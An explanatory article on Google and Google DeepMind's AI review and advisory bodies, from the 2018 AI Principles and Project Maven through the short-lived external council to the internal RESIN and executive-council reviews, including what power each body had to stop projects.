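# Responsibility and safety governance at Google and Google DeepMind

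## The company, its AI units and the kinds of power a review body can have

Google is among the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2017 the company and its laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, have set up councils, review teams and advisory groups to judge whether research projects, products and contracts should go ahead. Employees and executives fill most of the seats. Some of these groups have worked for years, but Google dissolved one within days of announcing it. Their names and stated duties are mostly public, but few of their decisions are, which makes it hard to tell what they have the power to stop.

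### Alphabet, Google and Google DeepMind

Google belongs to Alphabet, a listed holding company. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, describes Google as the largest of its businesses. Google has two segments. Google Services includes consumer products such as Search, YouTube, Android, Chrome and Maps, and the advertising that pays for most of them. Google Cloud sells computing and AI to other organizations. Alphabet groups its other businesses, such as the robotaxi company Waymo, under Other Bets. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, so he answers only to Alphabet's board of directors. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholders' votes.

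Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind as an independent company in 2010 and kept running it from London after Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Reuters in *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* (2026). Google already had its own AI group, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in the United States in 2011. For nine years after the purchase, Google owned two leading AI laboratories that worked separately.

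In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. According to Reuters, OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught Google off guard. The messages to staff were largely about speed. Hassabis told employees that they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply (*Announcing Google DeepMind*, 2023). Google Research remained a separate unit under another executive, James Manyika, and kept the work on responsible AI, according to the public version of the announcement (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). A year later, in April 2024, Pichai moved all remaining model-building into Google DeepMind and redistributed the responsibility teams as well (*Building for our AI future*). Since August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu has run the laboratory and reported to Pichai, and Hassabis has been its chair (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI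 momentum*, 2026).

The laboratory trains general AI models such as Gemini, which can write, code or answer questions. Product divisions build on the finished models, for instance to make the AI summaries in Search. Alphabet also separates the two in its accounts. Its *FAQs and General Information* lists the development costs of its general AI models as a group-level expense, outside the segments that earn money from them. All 15 of the company's products with half a billion users or more now use Gemini models, so one decision in the laboratory can reach a great many people through divisions that had no part in it.

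There are therefore at least two points at which someone could say no: when a model launches and when an application launches. A model may be dangerous regardless of what people build with it, and a harmless model may still make a bad medical adviser. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum inside Google DeepMind that reviews model launches, while application launches go through other channels. Contracts are a third case, because Google Cloud sells to outside customers. A sale to a defense ministry may involve no new model or product, so a reviewer who sees every model release could still miss it.

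The division of labor is not strict, though. Kavukcuoglu is also responsible for the team behind the Gemini app, so the laboratory now runs one of the company's biggest consumer products itself. The app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026.

### Project Maven and the 2018 AI Principles

Several of the review bodies apply rules that grew out of a dispute over a military contract. In April 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven to analyze drone footage with computer vision, because its analysts had far more video than they could review. The news site Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was helping. A Google spokesperson responded that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). This reassured few of the critics. *Google Workers Urge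 C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, in The New York Times, pointed out that software that interprets drone video could also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

In April employees wrote to Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven, and to publish and enforce a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures, while *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) put the number above 4,000. In May Gizmodo reported about a dozen resignations, and in June *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens. Google decided not to renew the Maven contract.

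Pichai then published the AI Principles, on June 7, 2018. They remained Google's rules for its AI work in that form until the company rewrote them in February 2025. Google (2018), in *AI at Google: our principles*, set out seven aims. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy by design, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that accord with the other principles. A second list named four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

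- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways that break internationally accepted norms;
- anything with a purpose that goes against widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

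This was less than the staff had asked for. They wanted no warfare technology of any kind, but Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The new rules may not even have excluded Maven, since a supporter of the contract could argue that the technology's principal purpose was to sort video, while an opponent could argue that its output directly facilitated injury.

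Kelleher made a similar complaint at the time, saying that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose" and that the surveillance clause rested on international norms that Google did not specify. The first item on the list of prohibitions was looser still, because it allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

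Pichai called the Principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and products. Vague standards can do this only if someone has the job of interpreting them and the authority to enforce their interpretation, and the June 2018 post named no one. A year later, Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* said the work had gone to a responsible innovation team for daily assessments, a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, and senior executives for the difficult cases.

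### Advice, approval, veto and escalation

Whether the interpretation sticks depends on what happens after a reviewer says no.

A body with advisory power has the right to be heard, but management decides what to do. One example is the AGI Futures Council, which consists of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. Google said in February 2026 that the council offers the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

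Approval power means a project needs the body's consent before it can proceed. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has this power on paper, since Google describes it as the forum that "approves model releases". Consent can come with conditions, and probably often does.

A veto is the right to stop a project for good. It differs from approval power because nobody else in the organization can give the consent that the body has withheld. The clearest example comes from medicine. US institutions that run regulated studies on people must submit them to an institutional review board (IRB), which can approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it, according to Kutztown University's *Review of Research*. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not approved, under *§ 56.112 Review by institution* in the eCFR,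 the US government's online copy of its regulations.

Officials sometimes try to override an IRB. *Inadequate IRB Records*, a page of findings from the US Department of Health and Human Services, includes a case in which a board voted to suspend research and an official of the institution rescinded or delayed the suspension. The department held that this broke federal rules. An IRB can be part of a university, and its members can be paid by the university, yet it can still have a real veto because an outside rule protects its decisions. A company can adopt the same rule for one of its own committees, but it can also repeal that rule unless something external prevents it.

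Escalation means passing a case to a more senior body, so it is a route to a decision rather than a power in itself. In Google's account of 2019, the responsible innovation team handled ordinary assessments and senior executives reviewed the complex ones. A reviewer who is worried about a risk can use escalation to alert someone with authority, but a project team can also use it to seek approval after being refused.

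### What a power is worth

Two committees with identical approval power on paper can behave very differently, and three facts account for much of the difference.

A review body's power depends partly on who appoints its members. An executive who can appoint reviewers can usually remove them too, and the reviewers know this. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Both help run the organization whose projects the council evaluates. As insiders, they understand the work and can see confidential material. Outsiders are freer to object, but the company has to trust them with confidential information for their objections to be of much use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit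 function* (2025) treats this tradeoff between independence and information security as unsolved, and suggests that AI developers may need hybrid arrangements that other industries have not yet tried.

If reviewers report to the executive whose launch is waiting for approval, they have to refuse their own boss to block it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes an arrangement already familiar to banks and other large companies, in which a team of internal auditors is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, usually to its audit committee. The auditors would check whether the company's risk management works, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a point of contact for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that auditing adds friction, that it depends on individual auditors' ability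 to spot practices that do not work, and that senior management can still capture the audit team. Reporting to the board also helps only if directors are willing to hear about problems.

The last is whether anyone publishes the refusals. Google wrote in 2019 that it had reviewed hundreds of AI projects in a year, but it described only three. All three went ahead, one of them (a paper on synthetic speech) on the condition that Google would not release the code or the models. Outsiders can therefore tell that reviewers sometimes attached conditions, but not what share of projects they turned down. Even a published figure of zero refusals would be ambiguous, because teams may drop doubtful projects before a formal decision. A review that deters bad proposals would then have the same record as one that approves everything. The IRB case above is public only because a regulator investigated and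 recorded its findings.

### Four questions for each body

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, break the design of such a body into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind, and its resources. For bodies that already exist, and that outsiders know mainly through company announcements, a shorter list is more practical:

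1. Who sits on it? This includes who chose the members and whom they work for.
2. What comes before it? A body may see every project of a certain type, or only the ones that somebody decides to send.
3. What may it decide? The answer is advice, approval or veto, and the verbs in official descriptions deserve some care, since "evaluates" and "advises" promise less than "approves".
4. Who can overrule it? There may be a formal route upward, or an executive may simply have the authority to go ahead regardless.

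The bodies themselves are these, in order of date. "By" marks a body that existed at the date given and may be older.

- 2017: DeepMind Ethics and Society, DeepMind's research unit on the social effects of AI, with outside fellows.
- By 2019: the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), the central Google team that reviewed projects against the AI Principles until Google split it in January 2024.
- By 2019: the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), the senior Google executives who decided the hardest AI Principles cases.
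- 2019: the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), Google's panel of outside advisers.
- By September 2024: the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), which reviews Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and appears in slides by Belias (2024), a policy manager there.
- By September 2024: the AGI Safety Council (ASC), a Google DeepMind group under co-founder Shane Legg that recommends measures against extreme risks from AGI.
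- By February 2026: the Launch Review forum, which approves Google DeepMind's model releases.
- By February 2026: the AGI Futures Council, which advises Alphabet's board and Google's management on the long-term effects of AGI.

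## DeepMind Ethics and Society and Google's 2019 external council

In October 2017, DeepMind recruited six outside advisers on AI for a new research unit. In March 2019, Google appointed eight outsiders to an AI advisory council, then dissolved it nine days later, before it had met.

### A research unit with six outside fellows

DeepMind launched Ethics and Society on October 3, 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that its aims were to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. Their premise was that people should keep meaningful control of every AI application, and they thought research was needed to find out what that meant in practice.

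Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit. Harding had been head of security policy for Google in Europe and, before that, an adviser to Britain's deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, according to Stanford HAI's *Verity Harding*. Legassick was a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). They started with eight employees. DeepMind had spent 18 months preparing the unit and wanted it to have about 25 people within a year, according to AI Business's *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group*. It is unclear whether the unit grew that large.

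The agenda was broad for so few people. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* lists topics including algorithmic bias, accountability and autonomous weapons. The Verge (2017) also lists the economic effects of automation and how to make intelligent systems share human moral values. Some of these problems already affected products in 2017, while others concerned systems that nobody had built yet.

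Harding and Legassick also published five principles for the unit's own research. The research should serve the global social and environmental good, be rigorous and evidence-based, be open, including about its funding, include diverse voices, and take account of public opinion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017). Science Trends reported that the principles also covered peer review and unrestricted grants, which leave recipients free to decide how to spend the money. A university could in theory use DeepMind's funds to criticize DeepMind. These are sensible rules for a company that pays for research about itself because they protect the credibility of the papers, but they do not oblige the company to act on the findings.

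Nine institutions signed up as partners. The Verge listed the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence among them, and BrainStation's *DeepMind’s New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* listed the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research and the think tank IPPR. A day after the launch, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced a series of public lectures with DeepMind for 2018. DeepMind later reported giving unrestricted grants to several universities, but it is unclear which of the original partners received money.

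The six fellows were unpaid and kept their jobs elsewhere. According to Gizmodo Australia, they included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle, the computer scientist Edward Felten and Christiana Figueres, who led the climate campaign Mission 2020. The other two were the economist Jeffrey Sachs, mentioned in Futurism's *A World Leader in AI Just Established an Ethics Committee*, and James Manyika, listed in Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017).

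### No say over DeepMind's projects

Legassick and Harding expected "advice and guidance" from the fellows. In a passage quoted by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, DeepMind went further and said the fellows would provide oversight, along with critical feedback and guidance on research strategy. That oversight was to cover only the unit's research. In the launch post, Legassick and Harding did not give the fellows or the unit's own staff the right to review a DeepMind project, delay a release or demand a reply from management.

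Quartz found no indication that Ethics and Society would examine DeepMind's own work. DeepMind did have outside review in one area. Nine independent experts, appointed by the company, reviewed its work with England's National Health Service, where its access to patient data had caused a scandal. Google had also promised an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but it never published the members' names. Ethics and Society was separate from both the expert panel and the board. DeepMind's general project reviews went to an internal committee that later became the Responsibility and Safety Council.

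The unit may still have influenced projects informally. DeepMind later wrote, in *We want AI to benefit the world*, that it had created the unit to guide the responsible development and deployment of AI, and that the unit's ethicists and policy researchers worked closely with its AI researchers to find ways to reduce risk. A colleague who raises a problem early in a project can sometimes achieve more than a committee that sees the finished system. But DeepMind does not seem to have published an example of a project that it changed or dropped on the unit's advice, so outsiders can credit the unit with informal advisory power at most.

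It is also hard to establish what the unit produced, despite its promise of openness. DeepMind had expected to publish the first research in early 2018. The public events are easier to trace. DeepMind supported public discussions and citizens' juries with the Royal Society and the RSA, a British charity. In citizens' juries, members of the public hear evidence about a question and deliberate on it. DeepMind (2022) also pointed to two years of research on ethics, including papers on decolonial AI, which applies criticism of colonialism to the technology, and on fairness to queer people. It is uncertain how much of that research came from Ethics and Society, which may no longer have existed by then.

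In September 2019, DeepMind still introduced Harding as the unit's co-lead in an episode of DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019). There is little later evidence about the unit. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in an online directory, is marked "This project has been put to rest", with no date or reason. The directory also gives the wrong founding year, so it is weak evidence even for the closure. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a closure.

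Harding went on to become DeepMind's global head of public policy. Manyika, an outside adviser in 2017, later took a senior job at Google and was running Google Research by the time of the 2023 merger. His move shows that an adviser's independence can be temporary, so a company that wants independent advisers over many years has to keep finding new ones. It does not show that his advice in 2017 was soft. Public accounts do not make clear what happened to Legassick and the rest of the staff, or when the fellowships ended.

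### Google's eight advisers

Google's own attempt was more formal. On March 26, 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), with named members, a one-year term and a schedule. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists the eight:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioral economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University;
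- Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa;
- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI and psychology at the University of Bath;
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace;
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics at Oxford;
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a company that works on automation and data in energy and defense;
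- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington;
- De Kai, a researcher in language technology and machine learning at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

The council's members were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and to speak for themselves rather than for their employers. Google planned to publish a report summarizing the discussions and encouraged them to share general lessons in their other work.

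The external council was to consider some of the hardest questions that arose under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, "providing diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google presented it as a complement to its internal governance, which consisted of the AI Principles reviews and the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives. Google did not mention launches or contracts. The external council could only advise, so Google's managers could have acted against its advice without having to overrule it.

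Bryson (2019), a member of the council, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that it was not an ethics board and that Google never meant it to have executive control. Its members were there to provide knowledge that Google lacked. Google had chosen a proposed policy on face recognition as the subject of the first meeting and wanted the members to "stress test" it for a whole day. Bryson estimated that this day was at least a quarter of the total time Google expected from them.

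This is slightly at odds with what Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and head of global affairs, had said earlier. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* reported that he wanted to see what agenda the members would set. Perhaps Google chose the first topic and left the later ones to the members.

A seat on such a council could have had some value. A face recognition policy can govern many products at once, so a good objection to the policy might have mattered more than a veto over one launch, if Google had listened. Bryson did not get the chance to ask, as she had intended, whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, the sound of their speech or how they hold a pen on a tablet.

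### From announcement to dissolution

Acquisti was the first to leave the council. On March 30 he posted on Twitter that he did not think it was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* in Becker's Hospital Review.

On April 1, a group of employees calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate published an open letter demanding James's removal. They described her as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). They also argued that people from vulnerable groups should be at the center of decisions about AI, because its harms fall unevenly and follow older patterns of discrimination. By choosing James, they wrote, Google had valued "proximity to power" above those people's wellbeing (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling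 for the removal of Kay Cole James*).

Someone who claimed credit for the appointment had defended it as a way to ensure "diversity of thought". In a part of the letter that Boing Boing (2019) reproduced, the employees called this a weaponization of the language of diversity. DeepMind had praised its fellows for the same quality in 2017, and no comparable revolt followed. The phrase covers any disagreement, including over whether some people should have equal rights, and the signatories did not accept that Google should seek advice from both sides of that question.

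More than 1,000 employees had backed the letter by April 2, according to Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). By April 4 there were more than 2,300, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), and one copy of the letter puts the number at 2,476. The organizers also claimed over 300 supporters from outside the company, in a post that Common Dreams (2019) reprinted.

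Like James, Gibbens faced calls for her removal, made in a separate petition that Vox reported on in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (2019). She had worked on the Global Hawk military drone before founding her company, and her appointment revived the dispute over Project Maven less than a year after Google decided to let that contract lapse.

The remaining members now had to explain in public why they stayed. Floridi wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice had been "a grave error". He had recommended that Google remove her if she did not resign, but he kept his seat. Bryson also stayed, and defended herself by saying that she knew worse about another member.

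On April 4 Google ended the council, saying, "It's become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted." The company said it was "going back to the drawing board", would continue to work responsibly on the issues AI raises, and would find different ways to get outside opinions. Its statement did not mention James, Gibbens, Acquisti or the petition.

### Three explanations for the collapse

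Many critics blamed the choice of members. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected outside experts' views that month, and several began with this criticism. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, complained that Google seemed to have asked "some important people we know" and had included only one philosopher. He thought a council on AI law with one lawyer would look just as odd. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted Google to seek out people with direct experience of AI's harms and to pay communities to review its products.

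Bryson disagreed. She asked her contacts at Google about the selection, and they said the company had looked for varied people who knew things it did not, would speak bluntly, and would still listen and change their minds. She thought that Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted by those criteria, and that the council would have tested its policy very well.

The criteria are reasonable, but Google had not published them. Irina Raicu, who ran the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, noted that the company had announced the council without explaining how it chose the members or what effect it hoped they would have. Staff had to guess why James was on the council, and many guessed that Google was courting conservatives in Washington.

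The second explanation is that the council was too weak to be worth having. Vox called membership an unpaid, "toothless" position and doubted that four meetings were enough to learn what Google was doing, let alone give useful guidance on it. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body with authority to say no to projects. Rashida Richardson, director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, asked for real oversight authority and public accountability, without which outsiders cannot tell whether such a body guides a company's ethics or merely approves its decisions. Jake Metcalf, an ethics researcher at Data & Society, said companies avoid such arrangements because they are comfortable with ethics as routine work, such as running a tool to detect bias, but terrified of ethics as a judgment on whether to abandon a product line.

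These criticisms of the council's design are mostly right, but they do not explain why Google shut the council down within nine days, since a committee with no power can last for years because it threatens nobody. The employees who signed the letter were not asking Google to give the council a veto. If anything, they took the council more seriously than its remit deserved, because they thought a seat on it would endorse James's views as worth hearing in Google's decisions.

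James (2019) blamed political intolerance in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, writing that employees had called her a bigot because they did not want a conservative voice on the council, and that Google had given in to "a rage mob". She compared their hostility with what she had faced at 12, as one of two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia. She argued that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views and understand them better.

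James has a point about the last part of her explanation, because the council never held the discussion Google created it to hold. But the signatories objected to her particular positions on transgender people and immigrants, which are hard to separate from her conservatism because they were part of her public work. Her explanation also does not fit the petition against Gibbens well, since that complaint was about military drones.

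James also unintentionally gave the signatories some support. She had found the invitation reassuring because her foundation relied on Google's products and worried that the company was suppressing conservative voices. After the dissolution, she asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". She evidently saw the seat as part of a political relationship as well as a request for advice. This is close to what the employees had suspected, though it is unknown whether Google's managers saw the seat that way.

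The dispute over members best explains when Google closed the council, and the council's lack of power probably explains why Google gave it up so easily. The company could have kept James and fought its staff, or removed her and confirmed what conservatives already believed about it. Dissolving the council avoided both and did Google little harm beyond embarrassment. No product was waiting for the council's consent, and nothing in the announcement bound the company to keep the council. The decision would have been harder if closing it had delayed a launch.

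### Independence, access and the duty to answer

The ATEAC members were more independent than the DeepMind employees who did most of the work at Ethics and Society. They had no salary from Google to lose and could criticize it freely, as Acquisti and Floridi did within days. DeepMind's fellows were in a similar position. In both cases, though, the company chose the outsiders, and Google showed how quickly it could dispense with them. DeepMind's institutional partners also had some independence. AI Now became a partner in 2017, and in 2019 Richardson was among the critics of Google's council, so the partnership had evidently not silenced the institute.

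Ethics and Society's employees worked alongside DeepMind's researchers and presumably saw projects long before their release. There is no public sign that the fellows had the same access. ATEAC's members would have seen at least one confidential document, the face recognition policy, but Google had not publicly committed to showing them products in development. They would have depended on Google to tell them what to ask about. Even with good access, four meetings would have been few for a company of Google's size, and Raicu doubted that such infrequent advice could change research or products that developers revised continuously.

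Neither company promised to respond to its advisers. DeepMind committed to publishing its unit's research, which is useful to other scholars but does not require managers to respond. Google's planned report would have summarized the council's discussions. Vox suggested that a better board would make specific recommendations in public, and that Google would have to say publicly whether it had followed them and why. Google would still make the final decision, but outsiders would be able to see when it had rejected advice.

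The report lapsed with the council. Bryson assumed that Google still had its face recognition policy, which no one on the council had tested.

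## Google's AI Principles reviews and the Advanced Technology Review Council

Google had created its external council to complement an internal review system, which continued without it. The internal reviewers, all Google employees, judged research papers, products and customer deals against the AI Principles, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. The internal reviewers held up projects on several occasions, a power the eight outside advisers did not have.

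### Three groups in 2018, three tiers in 2021

Google described its three review groups in December 2018, six months after it published the AI Principles. The Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) did the initial assessments, senior experts from across Alphabet advised, and the executive council handled the most complex issues, including decisions that affected several products. 9to5Google noted that the company did not name the leaders or members of any of these groups.

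RESIN started in 2018 with half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Jen Gennai founded and led it, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Its full-time and part-time members included social scientists, user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists, privacy advisers and lawyers. The team consulted the senior experts case by case. Google wrote in 2019 that these experts had the authority to make launch decisions, so some of RESIN's advisers probably ran the kind of work it was meant to question.

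By 2021 Google had rearranged the tiers. The first consisted of the product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy, user experience and abuse prevention. The second contained RESIN and separate review committees for Google Cloud, devices and health. The executive council remained at the top, and the senior experts no longer had their own tier. Google wrote that hundreds of employees in dozens of teams now took part in some way. The new arrangement gave more of the judgment to people who knew the products well but also worked for the divisions that wanted to sell them.

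Cloud had two committees. The first assessed Cloud's own AI products against each of the AI Principles and gave the developers a plan for bringing each product into line. The second reviewed early-stage deals in which a customer wanted custom AI. Its four members, all senior executives, had to agree on every decision, though the committee could also escalate a case. RESIN's reviewers took part in Cloud's reviews to keep decisions consistent with those elsewhere in the company.

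In 2020, Google created the Health Ethics Committee, which brought together specialists in fields including bioethics, clinical medicine, law and business. Employees could first take questions to an informal "Health Ethics Cafe", which referred the hardest ones to the committee.

### From request to decision

Any Google employee could request a review of a product, a research paper, a partnership or just an idea. RESIN also looked through planned research and customer deals for projects risky enough to need a formal review, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020).

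It is less clear whether a risky project could avoid review altogether. In 2021 Google wrote that it "encouraged" employees to engage with the process, but said that its Privacy Advisory Council reviewed all projects. A team could perhaps launch a project without an AI Principles review if it never asked for one and RESIN did not notice the project.

Once RESIN had accepted a case, its reviewers identified the relevant principles and estimated the scale of the possible benefits and harms. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a more formal method that they adopted that year. Reviewers multiplied the size of a harm by its likelihood and frequency, first assuming no safeguards, to see how much risk the safeguards would have to remove. They also counted the harm of not launching. For example, a diagnostic tool might be less accurate for some groups of patients, but withholding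 it could leave people without any diagnosis. Counting this harm is reasonable, but it also gives the team behind almost any useful product an argument for launching.

Reviewers then searched RESIN's library of past decisions for cases that resembled the new one. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, compares this step to case law. When the same technology kept coming up, the company could turn its decisions into a general policy.

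RESIN's library was only partly like case law. Courts usually publish their reasons, so lawyers can argue that a judge has treated two similar cases differently. RESIN's library was internal, so nobody outside Google could make that argument. The library also contained fictional scenarios, which reviewers used alongside the real cases. Employees on a six-month ethics fellowship wrote these scenarios about future problems such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people).

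Precedents helped give the vaguer AI Principles some content. Kelleher had complained in 2018 that the surveillance clause rested on unspecified norms. In 2022 RESIN began to pilot a framework for applying that clause. Reviewers were to consider what a tool was for, who would use it (a government, a company or an individual) and which safeguards might reduce the harm. Any acceptable use had to be legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate. This helped reviewers approve Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images. The framework partly answered Kelleher's complaint after four years, but land-use data was an easy case and gives little indication of how reviewers would have treated a police customer.

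Before deciding, reviewers could ask for changes to the project and for tests, such as tests for bias in a model. One published example is Face Match, which lets a Google home device recognize members of a household. Google left the feature off by default, tested it for bias by gender and skin tone, and had the device do the matching itself instead of sending images to the company. For Cloud AI Hub, a service through which outside organizations could share AI models, Google wrote special terms of service and promised to remove problematic content. Reviewers of datasets and models usually asked the team to publish documentation on how it had built and tested them.

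In another case, a Google researcher who had helped find five ways of fooling a deepfake detector asked for a review before publishing. Reviewers approved the paper because it could help others build better detectors, but they kept the model private. They had made a similar decision in 2019 about the paper on synthetic speech.

Google has described RESIN's power in two ways. In the one-page summary, reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application, which is approval power. In the 2022 report, they "provide launch guidance", and the listed results are approval, approval with recommendations or a more thorough rework, but not refusal. The 2020 report adds that "leadership" signed off on the safeguards, without specifying whose leadership. RESIN may have had real authority over ordinary projects, but no published rule required its consent before a launch.

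RESIN could refer a case to the executive council when the decision might affect several products or the issues were especially hard. Cloud's committees could also refer cases, and Google trained employees in how to escalate concerns. But Google did not explain who made the final decision on whether the council would hear a case, or whether a product team could appeal a rejection by RESIN to the council. If only product teams could appeal, every rejected project would have had a second chance, while a reviewer who thought a colleague had been too lenient would have had no similar way to challenge an approval.

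### The executives at the top

Google did not name its executive council in its public accounts from 2018 to 2020, referring only to senior executives or a senior council. Reuters used the name Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) in September 2021, and Google used it in its progress report later that year. The name may have appeared in print earlier.

In 2021 the ATRC had more than a dozen members, whom Reuters described as top executives and engineers. Google called it a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. Google does not appear to have published a list of members, their terms or how often they met. It is also not known whether members stood aside when the council discussed their own division's product, which must have happened fairly often because product executives sat on the council.

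Kent Walker, the head of global affairs who had spoken for Google about its external council, became chair of the Advanced Technology Review Council at some point after he oversaw the writing of the AI Principles in 2018. re:publica's *Kent Walker*, a speaker biography for a 2022 conference, already mentions the role. The Internet Governance Forum's undated *Mr. Kent Walker* also mentions it and is probably later, because it gives him thirty years of experience, while the re:publica biography gives him "nearly 30".

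In 2022 Google moved RESIN into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, which was part of Walker's global affairs division, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. That kept RESIN out of the product divisions whose launches it judged. But it also meant that Walker's division made the first assessment and Walker chaired the council that made the last one. A RESIN reviewer who had lost an argument inside global affairs had little reason to expect a fresh hearing from the ATRC.

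In 2020 Google wrote that the ATRC conducted a final review and could significantly change or stop a project. It could also make policy for several product areas at once. Google has not described any appeal against the council's decisions, but Sundar Pichai, as chief executive, could presumably have reversed them, and the ATRC could reverse them itself. By the definitions used here, it had strong approval power but no veto that would hold if Google's leadership changed its mind.

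In an October 2023 submission for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that Google had established a "Responsible AI Council" to assess "novel and high-risk issues in model development and deployment". Like the ATRC, this council included senior executives. The description does not mention the ATRC, so the council could be the same group under a new name, a successor or a separate body.

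Both councils consisted of senior executives and took the hardest AI questions, so it seems more likely that the ATRC was renamed or replaced than that the two operated side by side. But the new council's remit concerned models, while the ATRC had ruled on products and whole technologies. Walker's later biography is inconclusive, because people often leave old positions in their biographies. Google does not appear to have explained how the two councils are related.

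### Facial recognition, for sale and for celebrities

The first well-documented refusal dates from 2018. Customers in several industries had asked Google Cloud for facial recognition, and Cloud considered selling a general-purpose API, which would have let them build the technology into their own software. Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer one until Google had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The ATRC agreed and advised the team to develop narrow-purpose products instead.

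The executives confirmed a refusal that had started at a lower level. The case is therefore weaker evidence of the ATRC's independence than it first seems, because the council did not have to overrule a team that wanted to launch. It is better evidence for the system as a whole, since Google gave up sales despite customer demand.

Google's refusal to sell general-purpose facial recognition lasted at least three years. In July 2020 Google claimed to have been the first major company to decide against selling it, and it still cited the decision in its 2021 report. It does not appear to have announced a reversal since. Google did, however, use facial recognition in its own products, for example in Face Match.

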